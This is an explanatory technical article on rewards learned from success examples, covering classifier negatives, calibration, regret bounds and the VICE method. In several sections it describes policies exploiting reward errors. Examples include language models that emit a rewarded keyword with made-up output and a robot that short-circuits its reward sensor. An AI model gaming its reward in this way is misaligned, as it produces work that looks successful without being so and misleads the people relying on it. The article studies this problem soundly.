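# Rewards learned from examples of success: inference, uncertainty and exploitation by policies

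## Learning a reward from examples of success

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, and a number called the reward measures how well it is doing. Usually an engineer writes a formula for the reward. An alternative is to collect examples of the finished task, such as photographs, train a classifier to recognise them, and use the classifier's output as the reward. Robotics researchers have worked on this approach since at least 2018.

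Learning a reward from examples of success makes many tasks far easier to specify. But the learned reward is a statistical estimate with errors in it, and training tends to push behaviour towards errors that raise the reward. This is usually called exploitation, meaning that the policy gets high learned reward from states or behaviour that do not accomplish the task.

### One task and its vocabulary

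In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a real robot arm has to push a mug until the mug sits completely within a coaster. The mug starts in a different place each time.

The *state* $s$ is the situation at one moment, here a colour camera image of 84 by 84 pixels. (Strictly, an image is only an observation of the state, since the camera can miss things. That will matter below.) The *action* $a$ is a desired motion of the gripper. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* $r(s)$ scores a state, and the *return* adds up the rewards of a whole attempt:

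$$r(s_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2) + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) interpret discounting as a probability of $1-\gamma$ at every step that the attempt ends for good, with no further reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The robot has no model of how mugs slide, so it has to learn from attempts. For the mug task, Singh and colleagues ran about 6,200 time steps, or 90 minutes.

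### Four ways to state the task

An engineer can write the reward by hand. For a simulated version of the pushing task, Fu and colleagues quote this formula: minus the distance from the object to the goal, minus 0.2 times the distance from the object to the arm. It works well in simulation, where the program can look up the object's position. A real robot with a camera can't look it up, so laboratories have resorted to tracking fluids with thermal cameras and putting accelerometers on doors. A formula can also reward behavior that doesn't accomplish the task. Fu and colleagues repeat an old textbook example in which a vacuum-cleaning robot, rewarded for picking up dirt, could earn a high reward by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

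A person can instead give full demonstrations by moving the arm through the whole push or steering it remotely. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward from the recorded states and actions. Giving demonstrations is demanding because the person must know how to do the task with that particular arm.

A single goal image takes much less effort to provide. It might be enough for the mug, but Singh and colleagues also had the robot put a book on a shelf with several empty slots. A photograph shows the book in only one slot, and a robot trained to match it would head for that slot from every starting position. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) built a task in which the object changes size from one attempt to the next, so the robot can't match any earlier success.

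That leaves a set of *success examples*, which are states in which the task has been accomplished, without the actions that led to them. The person can create these by arranging the scene by hand, even using two arms where the robot has one, or can search for pictures on the internet. The number of examples used has varied widely. Singh and colleagues used 80 photographs for the mug, along with a person's answers to some questions during training. Eysenbach and colleagues used 200 examples for each of their main simulated tasks, and Fu and colleagues used 10,000 for the simulated pusher.

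Examples of success don't show how to achieve it, so the robot has to find the way by exploring. They also include no failures. A *success classifier* is a model that outputs how likely it is that a state is a success. If it were trained only on eighty photographs of a mug on a coaster, it could fit them perfectly by outputting "success" for every image. Training therefore also requires *negatives*, which are states labeled as failures. Fu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it was unclear how to sample negatives correctly. Their baseline took them from a policy acting at random and used as many negatives as successes.

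### What the classifier converges to

The choice of negatives looks like a practical detail, but it enters the reward directly. Write $p_+(s)$ for the density of the success examples and $q(s)$ for the density of the negatives. With equal numbers of each and the standard cross-entropy loss, training looks for the function $D$ that maximises

$$\int \big[\, p_+(s) \log D(s) + q(s) \log(1 - D(s)) \,\big]\, ds.$$

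If the classifier is flexible enough, its value at one state puts no constraint on its value at another, so we can maximise at each state separately. Fix $s$ and write $a = p_+(s)$, $b = q(s)$ and $y = D(s)$. The slope of $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$ is $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$. So

$$D(s) = \frac{p_+(s)}{p_+(s) + q(s)}.$$

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for a classifier that separates real data from a generator's output, and the same proof applies here.

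What the robot's owner wants is the probability that a state is a success, and by Bayes' rule that is

$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{success})\; p(\text{success})}{p(s)}.$$

The term $p(s \mid \text{success})$ is $p_+(s)$, so both formulas use it. But the second also needs $p(s)$, how often the state occurs, and $p(\text{success})$, how often the task is complete, and the photographs contain neither. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that even success examples and a record of the robot's own movements together cannot determine the second formula's value. If a person's examples show two strategies, nobody can tell which is more reliable without knowing how often the person tried each. They also describe a person who tidies things onto a shelf at eye level while the robot mostly handles the shelves near the floor. If we assume that the person and the robot visit each state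 equally often, the higher shelf appears to be the more successful place to put things.

An invented example shows how much the negatives matter. Suppose that 100 states make up a fair sample of the mug task. In 9 of them the mug stands squarely on the coaster. In 10 it stands at the rim, and the camera's angle hides whether the whole base is inside, which is true in 1 of the 10. In the other 81 the mug is elsewhere. So $p(\text{success})$ is 0.1, and nine tenths of the success examples show the mug squarely on the coaster and one tenth at the rim. By Bayes' rule, the probability of success is $0.9 \times 0.1 / 0.09 = 1$ for "squarely on" and $0.1 \times 0.1 / 0.1 = 0.1$ for "at the rim".

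Three classifiers are trained on the same success examples and differ only in their negatives. The percentages in the headings are the shares of negatives in each row, from top to bottom.

| State of the mug | Wanted probability | $D$, negatives from random motion (1%, 1%, 98%) | $D$, negatives from a policy that stalls at the rim (10%, 60%, 30%) | $D$, negatives from a policy that mostly succeeds (90%, 1%, 9%) |
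| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squarely on the coaster | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| At the rim | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Elsewhere | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Negatives collected from an arm that moves at random include almost no photographs of the mug at the rim. The success examples include a few, so a mug at the rim scores 0.91. Moving it from there onto the coaster adds only 0.08 to the score, when it should add 0.90. Using negatives from a policy that stalls at the rim corrects most of this error. If the negatives come from a policy that mostly succeeds, that policy's successes are labeled as failures, and a mug on the coaster scores lower than one at the rim.

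One choice of negatives gives the right answer after a correction. If the negatives are unlabelled draws from $p(s)$ itself, successes included, then $D/(1-D)$ equals $p_+(s)/p(s)$, and multiplying by $p(\text{success})$ gives exactly the probability of success given $s$. For the rim that is $0.5/0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. But this requires knowing $p(\text{success})$ and having a fair sample of $p(s)$, and the states that come up keep changing as the policy trains.

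### Errors, calibration and missing data

A *false positive* is a failure that the learned reward scores as a success, such as a mug hanging over the rim with a score of 0.91. A *false negative* is a success with a low score, which slows learning because the robot can finish the task and receive little reward. False positives do more harm because, as Singh and colleagues note, training pushes the policy towards high-scoring states.

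It's tempting to say that the cure is a classifier with honest probabilities. The technical term is *calibration*, agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should turn out correct. For a success classifier the condition is

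$$P(\text{success} \mid D(s) = v) = v \quad \text{for every value } v.$$

Earlier research found that the neural networks of its time were overconfident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families were both accurate and well calibrated.

But calibration buys less here than one might hope. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the standard counterexample, a constant function. A classifier that outputs 0.1 for each of the 100 mug states has perfect calibration, and as a reward it is useless. Calibration also holds only relative to some collection of states. The first classifier in the table is perfectly calibrated on its own training data, where 91% of rim images really do carry the label "success". It is badly wrong about the fair sample, where the figure is 10%. And even good calibration on the fair sample could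 disappear once a policy starts to seek out particular states. (Nor is calibration strictly necessary. Eysenbach and colleagues report that their method produced effective policies even though its classifier was poorly calibrated.)

A score of 0.5 can also reflect either chance in the outcome or a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds both times, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. Uncertainty that more data or knowledge would reduce is called *epistemic*. In machine learning, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), the term usually refers to uncertainty about a model's parameters after training.

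The uncertainty about the rim images is like the uncertainty about the coin. With ten thousand more photographs from the same camera, one in ten would still be a success, so the remaining uncertainty is noise in the labels. A second camera overhead would remove it, and cases like this are why Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the word "reducible" somewhat blurry. If the training data had no images of a mug lying on its side, the uncertainty about such an image is more like the uncertainty about the Swahili word, because a few labelled photographs would probably resolve it.

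For the sideways mug, $p_+(s)$ and $q(s)$ are both zero, so the formula for $D$ becomes 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the classifier doesn't need to be defined there. A neural network still outputs a number, which depends on how the network extrapolates. That number can be too high, which lets the policy exploit it, or too low. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the second problem in a maze with the start in one corner and the success examples in the opposite one. An ordinary classifier can put its boundary anywhere in between and give almost zero to every state the policy reaches, so the policy gets little indication of which states are closer to success.

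### When the reward changes

The simplest procedure is to train the classifier once and then run reinforcement learning on its output. This gives a *frozen reward*, which stays the same while the policy trains on it. With a *co-trained reward*, the classifier is trained again at intervals on the policy's new experience, for instance with the policy's recent states as negatives. In the table, a frozen reward stays in one column and a co-trained reward can move between columns, so the same photograph of a mug at the rim may score 0.91 early in training and 0.14 an hour later. Mistakes in a frozen reward remain throughout training, so the policy can find them at any point. Co-training can remove mistakes but can also introduce new ones.

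### Learning from few examples

Eighty photographs are not many for a neural network that starts from nothing. *Meta-learning* trains a model on many small learning problems so that it adapts to a new one from little data. The best-known method is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. Let each task $\mathcal{T}_i$ be one small classification problem, such as telling open drawers from closed ones, with its own loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}$. All tasks share the starting parameters $\theta$. The inner loop takes a gradient step (or a few) on a handful of examples from one task:

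$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_\theta).$$

The outer loop then tests each adapted model on fresh examples from its own task and moves the shared starting point to make those test losses smaller:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_{\theta_i'}).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The outer loop evaluates the loss at the adapted parameters $\theta_i'$ but updates $\theta$, so it has to differentiate through the inner gradient step. The initial parameters $\theta$ only need to perform well on a task after a few gradient steps, even if they perform poorly on every task before then. Finn and colleagues draw the new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the method is not guaranteed to work on a task unlike all of those.

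For a success classifier, this could mean learning "mug on coaster" from a few photographs after training on tasks with drawers and doors. It could also make it possible to refit a classifier many times with little compute, as some methods of measuring uncertainty require. Both uses would still need negative examples.

So for any system of this kind, we should ask where its negative examples come from, what reward it assigns to states unlike anything in the training data, and how well the policy completed the task, as measured by a *true reward*. A true reward is a measure of task completion that doesn't depend on the learned reward, such as the simulator's record of where the mug is or a person's verdict.

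## Why a policy finds the errors of a fixed success classifier

Engineers usually check a classifier by its *held-out accuracy*. They train it on part of the labelled data and measure how often it is right on the rest. Like calibration, this accuracy holds only for the collection of states that the examples came from, and a policy training on a frozen reward chooses which states to visit.

Write the learned reward as

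$$\hat r(s) = r(s) + e(s),$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $e$ is the classifier's error. Held-out accuracy is high when $e$ is near zero on most of the data. The policy maximises the sum, though, so it favours states where $e$ is large and positive, however few they are. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this argument about language models whose reward comes from people's comparisons of answers. They add that a changing policy also produces behaviour that was rare or absent in the original data, and good predictions on the old data don't guarantee good predictions there.

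### Ten successes and ten false positives

Suppose a robot can reach 1,000 states and the task is complete in 10 of them. The classifier labels all 10 correctly, but it also labels 1% of the 990 failures, about 10 states, as successes. It is 99% accurate, yet about half of the states it labels as successes are failures. If the robot could reach 100,000 states, with the same 10 successes and the same 1% false-positive rate, there would be about 1,000 false positives. The classifier would still be 99% accurate, but about 99% of the states it labels as successes would be failures.

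Accuracy depends on how many failures the classifier gets wrong, whereas the policy needs only one that it can reach. If errors fell independently on 1% of failures, the chance of at least one among 100 failures would be 63%, and among 500 it would be over 99%. (A neural network's errors aren't independent, because similar images tend to get similar scores. That probably means fewer separate errors, each covering a larger patch of states that is easier to hit and to stay in.)

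It might seem that the policy still has an even chance of ending up at a real success. That depends on where the states are. Let the nearest false positive lie 10 steps from the start and the nearest true success 40 steps away. Both score 1, the robot collects one reward on arrival, and the discount factor is 0.98. The two returns are

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.98^{40} \approx 0.45.$$

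So the optimal policy under this reward always goes to the false positive. The reinforcement learning is working correctly, and a better algorithm would only find this policy more reliably. The false positive doesn't need a full score to be preferred. Since $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$, a failure 10 steps away beats the real success if it scores above 0.55.

Failures that the classifier mistakes for success will often be easier to reach than real successes. To put a mug on a coaster, the arm has to reach the mug, make contact and push it in a controlled way. An odd arm pose or a gripper in front of the camera might also be classified as success, and takes only a few motions. While exploring, an untrained policy comes across nearby states first, so it can start repeating a rewarded failure before it has seen any success.

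The measured error rate therefore changes even though the classifier stays the same. While the arm wanders evenly over the 1,000 states, the classifier scores about 1% of the failures the arm visits as successes. After training, every attempt ends in the false positive, so the false-positive rate on final states is 100%.

A cleverer agent would not necessarily be able to work out which of its high scores are false. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper proves that without some assumption about the errors, no agent can do well in general. The proof pairs every possible world with a second one. Where a state's true reward is $r$ in the first world, it is $1-r$ in the second, and the errors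 differ so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its two true returns add up to a constant, so the higher its return in one world, the lower it is in the other.

*Regret* is the true return that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Under the theorem, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. This means that the robot can't identify the classifier's false positives from the score alone. It needs more labels, another sensor or an assumption about the errors.

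Everitt and colleagues also looked at weakening the optimisation by adding randomness, which helps when true high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In the worked example, a robot that picked a high-scoring state at random would be right half the time, while the robot that maximises would never be right. With 100,000 reachable states, picking at random would be right 1% of the time.

### Lin, Baweja and Held's injected errors

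Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested the effects of false positive and false negative rewards separately. An arm had to move its gripper to a goal position, and the true reward was positive within a small distance of the goal. In one set of runs they flipped each negative reward to positive with a fixed probability, and in the other they flipped positive rewards to negative. The algorithm learned the task even at a very large false-negative rate, but its performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate rose.

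Their explanation is that a false positive encourages the policy to keep returning to a state that doesn't accomplish the task. A false negative does less damage provided that some other success state still pays. Their formula for the return makes this precise. Suppose that the arm takes $d$ steps to reach any state with the positive reward $R_+$, receives $R_-$ on each step before that, and afterwards stays where the reward is positive. Its return is

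$$\frac{\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}\,(R_+ - R_-) + \frac{R_-}{1-\gamma}.$$

Only $d$ depends on the policy, and a smaller $d$ gives a larger return. The policy therefore maximises its return by going to whichever positively rewarded state it can reach soonest. A false positive adds another such state, possibly a closer one. If a false negative removes one, the policy can go to another.

This explanation fits a fixed classifier better than it fits the experiment, because the experiment's flips were random and no particular failure was rewarded consistently. One likely reason for the sharp drop is that failures vastly outnumber successes. If 1 in 100 of the states an arm visits is a success, flipping 10% of the failures produces about 10 false rewards for every real one. Flipping 90% of the successes leaves a tenth of the real rewards and adds no false ones.

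Lin and colleagues went on to build a reward with no false positives at all, which pays only when the camera image matches the goal image exactly. Exact matches almost never happen, so during training they replaced the intended goal with an image that the robot had in fact reached. In a simulated rope-pushing task, this came close to training on the simulator's own state. Three rewards based on learned image representations did not learn the task to reasonable accuracy, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the agent exploiting states with high learned reward. (They ran only two random seeds.)

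The exact-match reward needs a goal image, so it doesn't solve the problem of the book and the several empty slots. But we can make the same trade-off with any success classifier by raising the score that counts as a success. This removes some false positives but also misses some successes, and these results suggest that the trade-off is often worthwhile.

### What a low average error guarantees

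Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for any data distribution that gives some probability to every state and action, a small enough expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model has that error and still produces a policy with high regret.

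In the first result, we fix the distribution and then require an error small enough for it, whereas in the second we fix the error and then look for a distribution for which it is too large. A simplified version in which rewards depend only on states shows how both results work.

Let the average error under the data distribution be at most $\varepsilon$, and let every state have probability at least $d_{\min}$. Then the error at any single state is at most $\varepsilon/d_{\min}$, since a larger one would push the average above $\varepsilon$. Summed over an endless discounted attempt, the learned return of any policy is off by at most $\varepsilon/(d_{\min}(1-\gamma))$. A policy that is optimal for the learned reward can lose at most twice that amount, once because its own return looks too high and once because the best policy's return looks too low:

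$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{2\,\varepsilon}{d_{\min}\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

With the example's 1,000 equally likely states and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is $2{,}000\,\varepsilon$ times that return. To guarantee a loss of at most 10%, we need $\varepsilon \le 0.00005$. A single failure with a score of 1 adds 0.001 to the average error, which is already 20 times the limit. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate exceeds the limit by a factor of about 200. In this example, the guarantee therefore applies only to a classifier with no serious false positives.

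For the second result, suppose a failure state is closer than any success and makes up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A classifier that scores this state as a success and is perfect everywhere else has an average error below $\varepsilon$, but the optimal policy for its reward goes to the failure and earns no true reward. Collecting more data from the same distribution can lower $\varepsilon$, but it does little to correct errors on states that almost never appear in it.

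### Keeping the policy close to a reference

A common remedy is *regularisation*, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from a reference policy. For language models, the penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Fluri and colleagues proved that even with regularisation, a learned reward with low error can still lead to a policy with high regret.

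The formula for the best regularised policy, which Liu and colleagues derive for language models, helps to explain this. If we treat each whole attempt $y$ as a single choice, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r(y)/\lambda\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that the reference policy truly succeeds in 1 attempt in 10 and ends in a false positive in 1 in 1,000. If both score the same, regularisation keeps the ratio at 100 to 1 in favour of real success, which is a large improvement on pure maximisation. But if the false positive scores 1.0, the real success scores 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.02, the exponential favours the false positive by a factor of $e^{5} \approx 148$, and it becomes the more common outcome. If the reference policy almost never succeeds, there was little to preserve in the first place.

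Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtained a more positive result with a different penalty. They start from a proxy reward, learned or hand-written, that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. In four realistic settings, including traffic control and blood glucose regulation, the correlation broke down when they optimised the proxy, and the true reward fell below the base policy's. They proved that optimising the proxy minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the optimised and base policies visit, and it can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

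The choice of divergence matters most for rare behaviour. If a new policy always does what the base policy did 1 time in 1,000, the KL divergence is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ and the chi-squared divergence is 999. Making the behaviour ten times rarer in the base policy raises these to 9.2 and 9,999. A low average error gives the least protection against mistakes on rare behaviour, so the faster-growing chi-squared penalty suits the problem better. It still helps only if the base policy is worth staying close to, which isn't the case for a robot arm that starts from random motion.

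### Random flips and errors a policy can repeat

So far, the classifier has made the same mistake on every visit to a state. Errors can also be random. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), this difference matters more than the error rate. The studies cover language models trained with a *verifier*, an automatic check that gives an answer a reward of 1 or 0, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or running tests on code. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if its probability depends on some other property of the answer, such as a keyword, which the policy can learn to produce or avoid.

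For random errors, one number summarises how informative the verifier is. Write TPR for the share of correct answers that it accepts and FPR for the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

The gap in average reward between a correct answer and a wrong one is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that carries no information, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones.

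In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed in a simplified mathematical model that learning succeeds when $J$ is positive, though more slowly as $J$ shrinks, stalls when $J$ is zero, and reverses when $J$ is negative. They checked this by training a language model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

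| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The two rows with $J = 0.3$ are consistent with Lin and colleagues' claim that false positives do more harm than false negatives, though the difference is only 1.4 points. The mathematical model doesn't explain this difference, because in it late learning is faster with no false negatives. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so it's unclear whether the noisy runs would have caught up. Gupta and Joshi also cite an exception to the theory, a study in which one model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

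The classifier in the worked example has a $J$ of 0.99. If its errors were redrawn at random on each visit, the failure 10 steps away would receive an average reward of 0.01, worth 0.008 after discounting, which is far less than the 0.45 for the real success. If the errors instead always fall on the same states, the failure is worth more than the real success, even though the error rate and $J$ are unchanged.

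In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of systematic verifier errors on arithmetic problems. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code with made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report that it solved 0.6% of problems, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of ordinary reasoning and levelled off at 64.3%. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers.

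They also tried a verifier that accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and learning stalled. They then halved the range of accepted errors, allowing only those above the right answer or only those below it. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse, probably because the reward pushed the model consistently in one direction.

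Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese.

### From language models to robots

It is unclear how much of this applies to a robot with a success classifier. The evidence is narrow even for language models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy; 44 of them used Qwen models, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The models could also solve some problems before training. Rad and colleagues' analysis requires this, because training needs some correct answers to reinforce. A robot that starts from random motion may produce no successes for a long time. A verifier also judges one finished answer, so these experiments have no equivalent of the comparison between 10 steps and 40.

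The distinction between random and systematic errors should carry over to success classifiers, because it depends on whether a policy can learn to repeat an error. A frozen classifier gives the same image the same score every time, so its errors are systematic, apart from those caused by camera noise and changes in lighting. The reassuring results about random flips are therefore less relevant here. The difference between the two keywords also has a plausible counterpart. The arm would still learn most of the push from a false positive with the mug at the coaster's rim, but it would learn to stop pushing from one where the gripper hides the mug.

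Robots have one advantage over language models, which can write any word. An arm can't produce every possible image, so some of a classifier's errors will be out of its reach. How many remain within reach has to be determined by experiment, and the fixed classifiers that Fu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues used as baselines on manipulation tasks provide a test.

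## VICE: taking failure examples from the policy's own experience

Fu and colleagues used their fixed classifier as a baseline for the method they proposed, variational inverse control with events (VICE). VICE also starts from success examples, but it takes its negatives from the current policy's attempts and retrains the classifier after each round, so the reward is co-trained. If the policy finds a failure with a high score, that failure soon appears among the negatives.

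Fu and colleagues derive this simple procedure by treating control as a problem in probability. The derivation determines which number the policy receives as its reward, but the user chooses when during an attempt success should happen.

### Reward as the log-probability of an event

In *control as inference*, each time step has a binary variable $e_t$, which is 1 if some event happens at that step. The reward fixes the event's probability:

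$$p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{r(s_t, a_t)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(s_t, a_t) = \log p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t).$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward can't exceed 0. Subtracting a large enough constant makes any bounded reward meet this condition. The idea is older than VICE. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites work on it from 2006 onwards and calls $e_t$ an "optimality" variable. Fu and colleagues let the event be something a person cares about, such as the mug being on the coaster. The robot doesn't have to observe the event, because it needs only a probability, which a classifier can supply.

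Logarithms turn products into sums. If the event has probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 at three steps, the chance that it happens at all three is 0.36, and the three rewards add up to $\log 0.36$. So the higher the total reward of a sequence of states, the higher the chance that the event happens at all of its steps.

To get a policy, we suppose that the event happened and infer which actions probably led to it. Before we take the event into account, all actions are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, if one push at the last step succeeds with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, the policy chooses the better push twice as often. This corresponds to *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*, which maximises the reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices.

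Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that the correspondence is exact only if every action has a single certain outcome. When outcomes are random, exact inference gives risk-seeking policies. Suppose a gentle push leaves the mug where the event has probability 0.5, while a hard push is equally likely to leave it where the probability is 1 or where it is 0.01. The hard push succeeds with probability 0.505, so exact inference slightly favours it. But its average reward is about −2.3, compared with −0.69 for the gentle push.

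The problem is that conditioning on success changes the outcomes as well as the actions. Given that the hard push succeeded, the probability that the mug slid well is 99%, although in the world it is 50%. Fu and colleagues therefore hold the world's behaviour fixed and let only the policy vary. This is *variational inference*, which looks for the best approximation within a restricted family, and it gives the objective

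$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

(For someone who cares only about the chance of this one event, the hard push really is better, by half a percentage point. It is a bad risk only when we judge it by the average log-probability.)

### Success at every step, at one step, or at any step

The objective above rewards the event at every step, but the owner of a mug doesn't quite want that. Fu and colleagues define three *queries*, each a different condition on when the event should happen. Let $Q(s_t, a_t)$ be the log-probability of meeting the condition from step $t$ onwards after taking action $a_t$, and let $V(s_t) = \log \int e^{Q(s_t, a)}\, da$ be the corresponding value before choosing an action. A *backup* is the equation that computes $Q$ from the value of the next state.

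Under the ALL query, the event should happen at every step. This suits tasks such as balancing on a unicycle or keeping a car from colliding. The backup is

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \log p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) + \log E_{s_{t+1}}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big].$$

The AT query requires the event to happen at one chosen step $t^*$, such as the end of the attempt. It uses the same backup but includes the reward only at $t^*$.

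Under the ANY query, the event should happen at least once. Either it happens now, or it doesn't happen now and happens later:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \log\Big(p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) + p(e_t = 0 \mid s_t, a_t)\, E_{s_{t+1}}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]\Big).$$

These are the exact-inference versions. For random outcomes, Fu and colleagues derive variational versions too.

The ALL and ANY queries can rank the same two attempts differently. Suppose one attempt has an event probability of 0.5 at each of three steps, and another has probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.95. Under ALL, which uses the chance of the event at every step, the steady attempt scores 12.5% and the other about 1%. Under ANY, which uses the chance of at least one event, the steady attempt scores 87.5% and the other 96%, because ANY favours getting very close once over staying fairly close throughout.

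ANY can overstate the chance of success when the classifier is unsure, even in a task that seems to suit it, such as putting a mug on a coaster. The formula treats events at different steps as independent once we know the states. If a mug stays for 50 steps at the coaster's rim, where the camera can't show whether the base is inside and the probability of success is 0.1, the formula gives a chance of $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%, that it was on the coaster at least once. But a mug that doesn't move is either inside the whole time or never inside, so the chance is still 10%. A policy could therefore get a nearly perfect value by waiting in a doubtful state, even with a perfectly calibrated classifier.

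To see how the queries change behaviour, Fu and colleagues first set the event probabilities by hand instead of using a classifier. The probability fell exponentially with distance from the target. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot has to reach a target position, and in Lobber, an arm has to throw a block to a target position. Each row gives the mean of five trials, with the reported spread in brackets.

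| Task | Query | Average distance | Minimum distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | ANY | 1.35 (0.20) | 0.97 (0.46) |
| HalfCheetah | ALL | 1.33 (0.16) | 2.01 (0.48) |
| HalfCheetah | random policy | 8.95 (5.37) | 5.41 (2.67) |
| Lobber | ANY | 0.61 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.20) |
| Lobber | ALL | 0.59 (0.11) | 0.36 (0.21) |
| Lobber | random policy | 0.93 (0.01) | 0.91 (0.01) |

The two queries gave almost the same average distance, but under ANY the robot or block got closer to the target at its nearest point. This is expected, since ALL penalises every time step spent away from the target. But the evidence is fairly weak. The Lobber difference of 0.11 is smaller than the spread between trials. The HalfCheetah difference is larger, but its ALL row has a minimum distance above its average distance, which is impossible within one attempt. Either the two columns summarise the runs in different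 ways or one of the numbers is wrong.

### The training loop

When the event probabilities can't be written by hand, VICE learns them from examples, and the query determines which examples it needs. If the query requires the event to happen at every step, the examples are full expert demonstrations, and the problem is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If the event only has to happen once, the examples need to include only the moments when it happened, which lets Fu and colleagues extend inverse reinforcement learning to success examples.

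Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Label all of these as failures and the success examples as successes, and train the classifier to separate them.
3. Compute a reward from the classifier and update the policy under the chosen query.

The classifier has an unusual form:

$$D(s, a) = \frac{p_\theta(s, a)}{p_\theta(s, a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

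Here $p_\theta$ is the output of a neural network, and classifier training changes only this term. The other term, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability of the action under the current policy, which can be read directly from the policy's output.

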